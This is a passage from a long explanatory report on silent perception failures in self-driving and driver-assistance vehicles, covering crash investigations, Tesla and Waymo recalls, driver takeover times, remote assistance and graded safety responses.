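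Such a filter could considerably increase the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor with a 5% false alarm rate passed its alarms to SPARQ, and the errors of the two were independent, the combined false alarm rate would be about 0.4%. About one alarm in 48 would be real, instead of one in 530, and the system would still catch 87% of dangerous episodes. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because SPARQ treats the first monitor's hint as true. If that monitor wrongly reported an obstacle directly ahead, SPARQ would probably classify the plan as unsafe.

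Both methods also depend on another component detecting the error. Antonante and colleagues assume that at least one perception module is right, and SPARQ receives its hint from a separate monitor. If the camera and the lidar both miss the ladder, neither method has an alternative scene to evaluate.

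## What have crash investigations and recalls found?

In the tests described so far, researchers knew the right answer for every scene, but investigators of a crash on a public road have to work it out from logs, video and interviews. From the logs, they can establish which measurements arrived, how the software interpreted them and when it warned anyone. Why the software went wrong usually has to be inferred, often by the company that built it.

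The vehicles in these cases also differ in who could have caught the error. Cruise and Waymo taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance feature. In Uber's test car in Tempe, software did all the driving, and there was an operator whose job was to watch it.

### Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, a case closely resembling the example of the person with the cart. The road had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, examined the car's records. The table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

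| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
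| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends and a warning sounds |

Radar and lidar had both detected her by the time the car was about 100 metres away. The forecasts went wrong because the software based them on the object's label. It expected anything labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" to follow its lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

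The NTSB found that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and its design did not allow for jaywalking. Engineers had therefore written part of the model boundary into the software. Gaps in the training data may also have contributed. The changing labels suggest that the software had no good match for a person beside a bicycle, but this is an inference, because the NTSB's account covers only the labels and not the training data. The road was inside the operational design domain, as Uber allowed tests on city streets, at night and at up to 45 mph.

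The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress planned braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software could brake up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

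When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from her. It needed about 26 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, so braking within the limit could no longer prevent the crash. But in an idealised calculation, full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. Uber's software switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it took over the driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies.

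The failure was silent because the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its only warning came too late to act on. The changing labels in the log were a sign of trouble that a check for consistency over time could have caught. The published timeline gives no class probabilities, so it is unclear how confident the software was in each label.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB concludes that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's risk assessment, Uber's supervision of operators and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. The discarded tracking history appears in the technical findings, but the NTSB does not list it as the probable cause or a contributing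 factor.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. Uber reported that this version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This supports the view that the sensors had supplied enough information. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new version contained other changes. The result doesn't show which change mattered, or how the software would handle a different kind of unfamiliar road user.

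### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath. Cruise commissioned a technical report on the crash from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and published it (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash.

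Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the report's separate timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). In the merged timeline, the taxi began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi then tracked her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It began to brake because it detected occupied space ahead, although it had not identified what was there. This class-free detection, described earlier, worked when the pedestrian label did not, but it slowed the taxi by only 0.5 mph before impact.

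According to Exponent, the taxi misread the collision and moved again in the following steps:

1. The software detected a collision, then used its most recent object track to work out which side of the car had been hit.
2. The woman was so low and so close that the relevant lidar sensors had a view of only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the taxi, and the software recorded a side impact.
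3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a less severe response, in which the taxi pulls over to the outermost lane.
4. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
5. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the taxi moved off. It dragged the woman for about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

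A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The taxi finally stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent rates, which put the software into a degraded state about 4 seconds after the dragging began. Koopman notes that the taxi could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The wheel sensors that triggered the stop do not depend on the software's perception of its surroundings, and they detected a fault in the car's movement rather than the presence of a person.

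Exponent also concluded that the unstable label did not affect the response after the collision, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The harmful error was in the estimated position, which better-calibrated class probabilities would not have corrected.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent writes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, using a calculation from the same report, argues that braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane would have prevented any contact. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead, and the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 4.8 metres, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for the computer and brakes to respond. Whether it could have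 stopped in time therefore depends on the response delay assumed. Koopman also argues, more convincingly, that the taxi could have slowed down seconds earlier, since it had tracked a pedestrian stopped in traffic beside it. Exponent lists the lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, and accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact.

Regulators were slow to get the full account. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in the same filing. Cruise staff briefed NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day. They played or tried to play the full video over a faulty internet connection, but did not point out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

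Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. In the US, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for self-driving vehicles is often a software update. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that the updated taxi would have remained stationary in the October crash. Like Uber's replay, this shows that engineers could correct the software's response to a specific sequence of events after it had happened.

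### Tesla's degradation detection

The NHTSA inquiry mentioned in the previous section concerns Tesla's degradation detection system, a safety monitor, as much as the driving software. Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to drop radar. NHTSA suspects that the monitor misses glare, fog and airborne dust, but has not concluded that a defect exists.

The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024 over four crashes. It had counted nine, one of them fatal, by 18 March 2026, when it moved the case to a more detailed stage called an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes silent failures in the crashes the agency reviewed, in which FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

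Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This fits the earlier concern that a detector and its monitor can share blind spots. However, the summary includes no camera images or confidence scores, so it is not enough to establish that glare or dust caused both the detector and the monitor to fail.

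Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. This is a weak claim, because "affected" need not mean "prevented", and the update would apparently not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

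For each kind of poor visibility, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. These intervals determine whether a driver could have acted on the warning. At 70 mph, a car travels 31 metres every second.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list only those its engineers have already identified, so even a thorough reply could omit some. The agency asks about the confidence threshold that triggers an alert and the number of training examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It also asks whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking made the system miss more real hazards, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

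One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla has publicly presented poor visibility as a largely solved problem. On an April 2025 earnings call, it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The letter quotes a company post saying that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, and one from chief executive Elon Musk saying that it can operate in all conditions. Tesla's website states, in smaller print, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each of its public claims is accurate.

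According to another quoted post, FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, because Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That mileage makes it more likely that a rare event appears in the recordings, but it does not mean that engineers found the event, labelled it correctly and trained on enough examples of it. The agency's question about fog, glare and dust is therefore more informative than the mileage.

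NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) said the engineering analysis covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles but reported no conclusion. The article also reported that on 13 October a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash cannot yet be grouped with the other nine.

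### Waymo's recalls

Waymo often discovered the behaviour described in its recall filings without a serious crash. The standard form has fields for the defect, its cause and any warning that may occur, and Waymo left the last two blank in the three filings below. The defect descriptions still indicate where in the pipeline the problem lay, but not whether the software registered low confidence at the time.

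| Case | What the evidence indicates | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | The taxi detected the water, slowed and continued | Decision-making |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | The taxis did not recognise the closure signs | Recognition |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | The taxis drove between cones into active roadworks | Recognition, decision-making or both |
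| School buses, autumn 2025 | The taxis slowed or stopped, then set off too early | Prediction and decision-making |
| School buses after the software fix | The taxis still passed stopped buses | Open |

The flooded-road case began on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied taxi met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. This suggests a failure in decision-making, since the software had registered the hazard. The word "potentially" leaves some room for a perception error, because the software could also have continued because it underestimated the depth.

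Waymo's interim remedy, which covered 3,791 vehicles, used weather controls and map changes to keep taxis away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain without making the software better at handling water, and it depends on forecasting floods. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

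The construction-zone recall covers two groups of events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) first describes six cases in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which taxis did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. These are the clearest recognition failures in Waymo's filings. They resemble the failure of the simulated planner that ignored a roadworks sign when the usual cones were missing, although the filing does not show whether the Phoenix signs differed from those in Waymo's training data.

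In the second group, on 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to the taxis giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A taxi may therefore have identified the cones correctly but crossed the line because it treated something else as more dangerous, or it may never have identified a closed lane.

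The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made taxis slow down when they detect that they might be in one. The last change helps when a taxi is uncertain, because it doesn't require a definite identification, but a taxi that detects no evidence of a construction zone still won't slow down. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

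*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three taxis entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, after the update. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo said the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV's published reasons show that taxis entered closures again after the corrective work, but not whether recognition or decision-making failed.

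An update to one module can expose a weakness in another, as happened when Waymo's taxis encountered school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes taxis that slowed or stopped for a bus and then set off while its signals were still active. The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, it sometimes classified the waiting taxi as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the taxi moved.

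The taxis had responded to the buses, so a simple failure to detect them does not explain the behaviour. According to Waymo, the rule had not caused the problem before the new forecasts activated it in the wrong situation. Waymo found the first known event, on 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers traced the pattern in October, and all affected vehicles had the corrected software by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

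Taxis continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix, though not necessarily for the same reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The taxi stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus, as did five human-driven vehicles. Unlike the failures in which a taxi relied on its own wrong conclusion, this one was not silent, because the software requested help before the taxi moved on.

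NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency announced a query covering 2,895 vehicles on 9 November, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency aims to identify what caused the later incidents. The Austin case suggests at least one cause that the original software fix did not address, but it is too early to say whether that cause explains the other incidents.

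### Missing reports and missing miles

Cases like these can show that a failure happened and sometimes how, but they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because an error usually enters the public record only after a crash, a complaint, a citation or an inspection of the logs. If a self-driving taxi fails to detect a ladder beside its path but drives safely past, there may be no report.

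The count also depends on how closely violations are monitored. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo taxis, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Concluding that the taxis behaved worse in Austin would require knowing how many buses in each city had cameras and how often taxis met them.

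Companies may not find all of their own cases either. Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Some reports that do reach the agency are of little use to outsiders. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped on a freeway and another vehicle hit it. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports, but Tesla had redacted the narrative, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. The software might have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, or it might have stopped because the driver was asleep or ill.

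Much of the detailed evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result. Uber supplied the data for the Tempe timeline, and an Uber executive was a member of the NTSB's technical group. Cruise paid for Exponent's investigation, and Waymo wrote its own recall descriptions. Such accounts can still be accurate, and Exponent's report contains findings that damaged Cruise. Company involvement is also hard to avoid, because outside investigators can rarely interpret such software without its developer's help. But because the companies have an interest in the result, the raw measurements and the sequence of events usually deserve more trust than a company's claim that an update would have prevented the crash.

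The largest gap in the evidence is exposure, the total number of miles or encounters in which the recorded failures occurred. Nine crashes in poor visibility would be a high rate if drivers had used FSD for 100,000 miles in such conditions, but a much lower one if they had used it for 100 million. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate miles in fog or glare from miles in clear weather. The evidence from Waymo's construction-zone recall lacks a count of the closures the taxis handled correctly.

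A single crash is too little data to estimate a rate precisely, even when the mileage is known. The October 2023 crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in over five million miles, according to the company. One event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate from about one per 200 million miles to about one per 900,000 miles. Uber's record before the Tempe crash was also a poor guide to the risk to pedestrians. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but they were the striking vehicle in only two, and neither involved a pedestrian.

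Accidents involving Waymo's taxis in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The number of crashes can rise while the rate falls if mileage grows faster than crashes. For example, four times the mileage with three times the crashes would lower the rate by a quarter.

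Potter reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. These are the company's own figures, but the Los Angeles Times also describes the taxis as relatively safe and says they have caused few significant injuries. If Waymo's comparison is fair, its fleet can have the failures described above and still be safer than human drivers on average.

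A low average crash rate is weaker evidence about silent failures in particular. It combines many software versions, including the one that introduced the school-bus problem, and mostly reflects ordinary traffic, where most miles are driven. It also includes crashes in which another driver was at fault and leaves out dangerous errors that did not lead to a collision. None of the 12 school-bus citations in Waymo's recall filing involved a collision, so a crash rate would not include them.

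## What can a driver, a remote operator or the vehicle do with a warning?

Uber's test car in Tempe sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the operator or the brakes to do much. A warning helps only if the driver, remote operator or vehicle still has time to act and a safe way to do so.

### How far the car travels before it stops

A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres during every second of delay. The table breaks down the delay when a driver has to act on a warning. The driver's time is an average from experiments, and the other times are assumptions.

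| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The error begins and a monitor detects it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The car confirms the problem and alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver starts to steer or brake | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s² | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 8.0 s | 175 m |

Suppose the monitor could first detect the error 120 metres from an obstacle. The driver would start braking with 9 metres left, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 100 km/h. If the car braked by itself as soon as the monitor detected the error, it would stop 41 metres before the obstacle.

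Some drivers also take much longer than the average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, mainly about Level 3 driving, where the car requests a takeover. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which the mean time from request to first deliberate input was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. A driver who needs 6 seconds adds about 100 metres to the total in the table.

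The studies in the review recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds, which is 150 to 450 metres at this speed. A monitor that has to warn so early has less information about the hazard and will be wrong more often. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin, instead of using one fixed time for everyone.

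Some cars give far less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping and issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane. That leaves so little time to act that these failures still count as silent.

### Drivers who get no alert

When no alert comes, the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, measured how long drivers take to respond when a car drifts out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 144 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds. All the hands-on drivers acted before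 the car crossed the lane boundary. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found that the response also depends on how severe the steering failure is and how mentally occupied the driver is.

A display might help by showing drivers what the software has detected, so that they can spot what is missing. Wang and colleagues tested this in their April 2026 study with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. Each driver had one of four versions of a head-up display:

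- no added information
- coloured boxes and labels around the objects the software had detected
- the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds
- both the boxes and the path

Half of the drivers drove by day and half by night. Each encountered six silent failures, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Each time, the display left out the box around the hazard, showed a path running into it, or both. The researchers recorded whether and when drivers took over, measured their brain and muscle activity, and used questionnaires to assess their trust and how well they felt they understood the scene (situation awareness).

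The paper gives outcomes for 218 of the 288 events. Drivers took over in 186 of them and did not in the other 32. None of the displays had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Lighting and the visibility of the hazard mattered far more. With other factors held constant, the odds of a takeover were about one fifteenth as high at night as by day, and nine times higher for hazards in plain view than for hidden ones.

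The case for the displays rests on an indirect effect. In the researchers' path analysis, all three raised situation awareness, and drivers with higher awareness were more likely to take over. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just caught a failure might have given a higher rating for that reason, as Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The paper's tables also show lower awareness at night, while its discussion describes higher awareness and bases a "night-time vigilance effect" on it.

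Showing boxes alone raised awareness more than showing boxes and the planned path together, perhaps because the combined display was too crowded. Both displays that included the planned path raised trust, by 16 and 21 points on a scale where answers ran from 0 to 91, but more trust is a doubtful benefit when the path leads into a pedestrian.

A "successful" takeover in this study may still have been too late to prevent a crash, because it counted as soon as the driver pressed the brake or turned the wheel far enough, and the simulation then skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. A car braking fully from 50 km/h needs about as much road to stop as it covers in 1 second at that speed, so many of these drivers could have avoided a crash only by steering. They had also practised with a silent failure beforehand and met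 six in one drive, whereas an ordinary driver might meet one after months of uneventful trips.

Those uneventful trips are themselves a hazard. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people each made five simulated city commutes over about two weeks. A camera-based system warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. One group's driving system seemed to handle everything, while the other's sometimes reached a stated limit, requested a takeover and switched off 4 seconds later. Both groups also experienced failures without warning.

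Even with gaze monitoring, the number of critical responses to these failures was "alarming", according to the paper. Drivers who had experienced the stated limits were better at watching the road and intervening. Gaze monitoring still allows long gaps in attention, since a car at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the 5 seconds before a warning. It also cannot detect whether a driver looking at the road expects to have to act.

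Experiencing a failure seems to make people more watchful, at least for a while. In an experiment described by the vehicle-testing company DEKRA, people spent 35% of the time monitoring the drive at first, about 44% after a false alarm and 54% after a silent error. It would be irresponsible to train drivers by exposing them to real silent failures on the road, but a car can state its limits and hand over control when it reaches them.

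### Does it help to display the software's confidence?

Experiments with confidence displays have had mixed results. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, a simple human-like symbol of uncertainty raised awareness and trust. In the other, by Helldin and colleagues, drivers shown uncertainty as abstract bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less. The second result may be better for safety, because the drivers acted earlier and their lower trust may have been justified.

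Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether such a display works. *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that richer displays of what the system was doing increased trust and perceived usefulness in a simulator. This shows that drivers like the display, but not that they will catch more errors with it.

Drivers may also learn to ignore a confidence bar. If it drops 20 times an hour and one drop in 10,000 precedes real danger, a driver will see a meaningful drop about once every 500 hours. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) followed a driver-assistance system over 14 months and 354,768 miles, and found that drivers responded quickly to its alerts and showed no sign of growing used to them. But those alerts were instructions to pay attention or take over, whereas a drop in a confidence bar doesn't call for a definite action.

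The larger problem is that the bar can show only the software's own estimate. If the detector gives the person with the cart a 95% score for "cyclist", the bar stays nearly full and may reassure a driver who had begun to doubt the software. With the boxes that Wang and colleagues tested, a driver can notice that one is missing even when the software reports no uncertainty. The boxes would help less in the cart example, where the person would have a box with the wrong label.

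### Remote assistance

A driverless taxi can send a question to a person in an operations centre, who in most cases gives advice while the software continues to drive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, draws on answers from seven US companies. Among them, Tesla was an exception because its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

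Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds to its US staff and 250 to its overseas staff, who make up half of the total. With the longer delay, a car at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres during the round trip, not counting the time someone needs to look at the scene. Remote assistance therefore suits questions that can wait, such as whether a stopped taxi may pass a parked lorry, but not emergency braking.

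Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. A taxi that classifies the person with the cart as a cyclist with high confidence sends no request. The operator's answer can also be wrong, as it was for the school bus in Austin. The companies told the senator's office that their vehicles can reject dangerous advice, but a vehicle that requests help because it can't determine whether a bus has active signals has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

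### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote assistant a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that its taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that some taxis waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

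The official account is more severe, with more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. That would be half of the 3,000 vehicles Waymo had in all its cities two months later, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three taxis obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

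The taxis registered uncertainty and requested help, so these were not silent failures. A safety engineer would want any single taxi to do the same. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The requests, which would be independent on a normal day, all had the same cause and went to the same group of people.

When remote assistants are overloaded, a rough calculation suggests that doubling the time taxis drive between requests for help could cut the number of stationary taxis by almost three quarters. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026. Suppose all of them serve 1,000 taxis in one city and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 a minute. If each taxi drives for 3 minutes between requests, the queue grows until a taxi stands for about 4 minutes for every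 3 it drives, and 58% of the fleet is stationary at any moment. If each taxi drives for 6 minutes between requests, 16% of the fleet is stationary.

The real request rates are unknown, since all seven companies refused to disclose them to the senator's office. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith lists other possible contributors, including poor sorting of requests and robotaxis that blocked one another. When robotaxis block one another, answering requests in order of arrival would not clear the jam, because the car at the front has to move first.

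Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but if the software misjudges a dark junction, the car is now more likely to act on the mistake without a human check.

### Is stopping safe?

When a driverless vehicle can't continue its trip safely, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Several companies told the senator's office that their vehicles do this, typically by pulling over, if they lose contact with remote staff. The outage showed that a stopped vehicle can still pose far more than minimal risk. Smith has argued for four years that the SAE definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a vehicle that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, does not meet that standard and arguably should not count as Level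 4.

The two fatal Tesla crashes of October 2025 mentioned in the previous section show how dangerous a stationary car can be on a fast road. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that a lorry hit a 2020 Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that a pickup truck struck a 2020 Model 3 standing on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to the regulator list driver assistance as "verified engaged" and the cars' speed as zero.

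Tesla has not disclosed why the cars stopped, and the Florida Highway Patrol said it did not know the reason for the stop on Interstate 4. Needless braking is one possible cause. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that drivers in the federal inquiry into such braking said no car came to a complete stop. This is slight evidence against that explanation, but the inquiry covered cars from 2021 and 2022, not 2020. It is also not known whether either car was making a deliberate safety stop, so the crashes are not evidence that such a response failed.

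They do show the risk of stopping in a live lane. A lorry driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop. At night, the driver may travel some of that distance before realising that the lights ahead are not moving.

Pulling over is usually better, but the car must find a free space and steer into it, often using the same perception system that triggered the warning. The Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

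### Graded responses

A car that can only continue or stop has to wait until it is fairly sure of danger, because a needless stop is also risky. Slowing down needlessly does less harm. Suppose a collision does 1,000 units of harm and a full stop in traffic does 50, mostly from the risk of being hit from behind. Slowing down does 1 unit of harm and prevents 70% of collisions. The table gives the expected harm from each response, with the lowest in bold.

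| Chance of a real hazard | Continue | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **1** | 1.3 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | **4** | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | **31** | 50 |
| 30% | 300 | 91 | **50** |

With only two options, the car should keep its speed until the chance of a hazard reaches 5%. If it can also slow down, it should start slowing at about 0.14%. These thresholds are based on invented penalties, and the penalty for slowing down would be higher on a busy motorway. But because most alarms are false, developers can use a much more sensitive monitor if the car's response does little harm when the alarm is wrong.

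An operator can likewise act across a whole fleet by lowering speeds, avoiding certain roads or pausing service in bad weather, as Waymo did when it restricted driving on roads likely to flood. In a power outage, it could send fewer taxis into the affected area before the queue builds up.

Graded responses depend on the software's estimate of the hazard. If it puts the chance of a hazard near zero, the response in the table is to continue, even if the estimate is badly wrong. Limits set in advance, such as a lower speed in fog, apply whether or not the car's monitor has detected a problem. Assuming half a second to react, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 39 metres to stop, compared with 79 metres at 30 metres per second.

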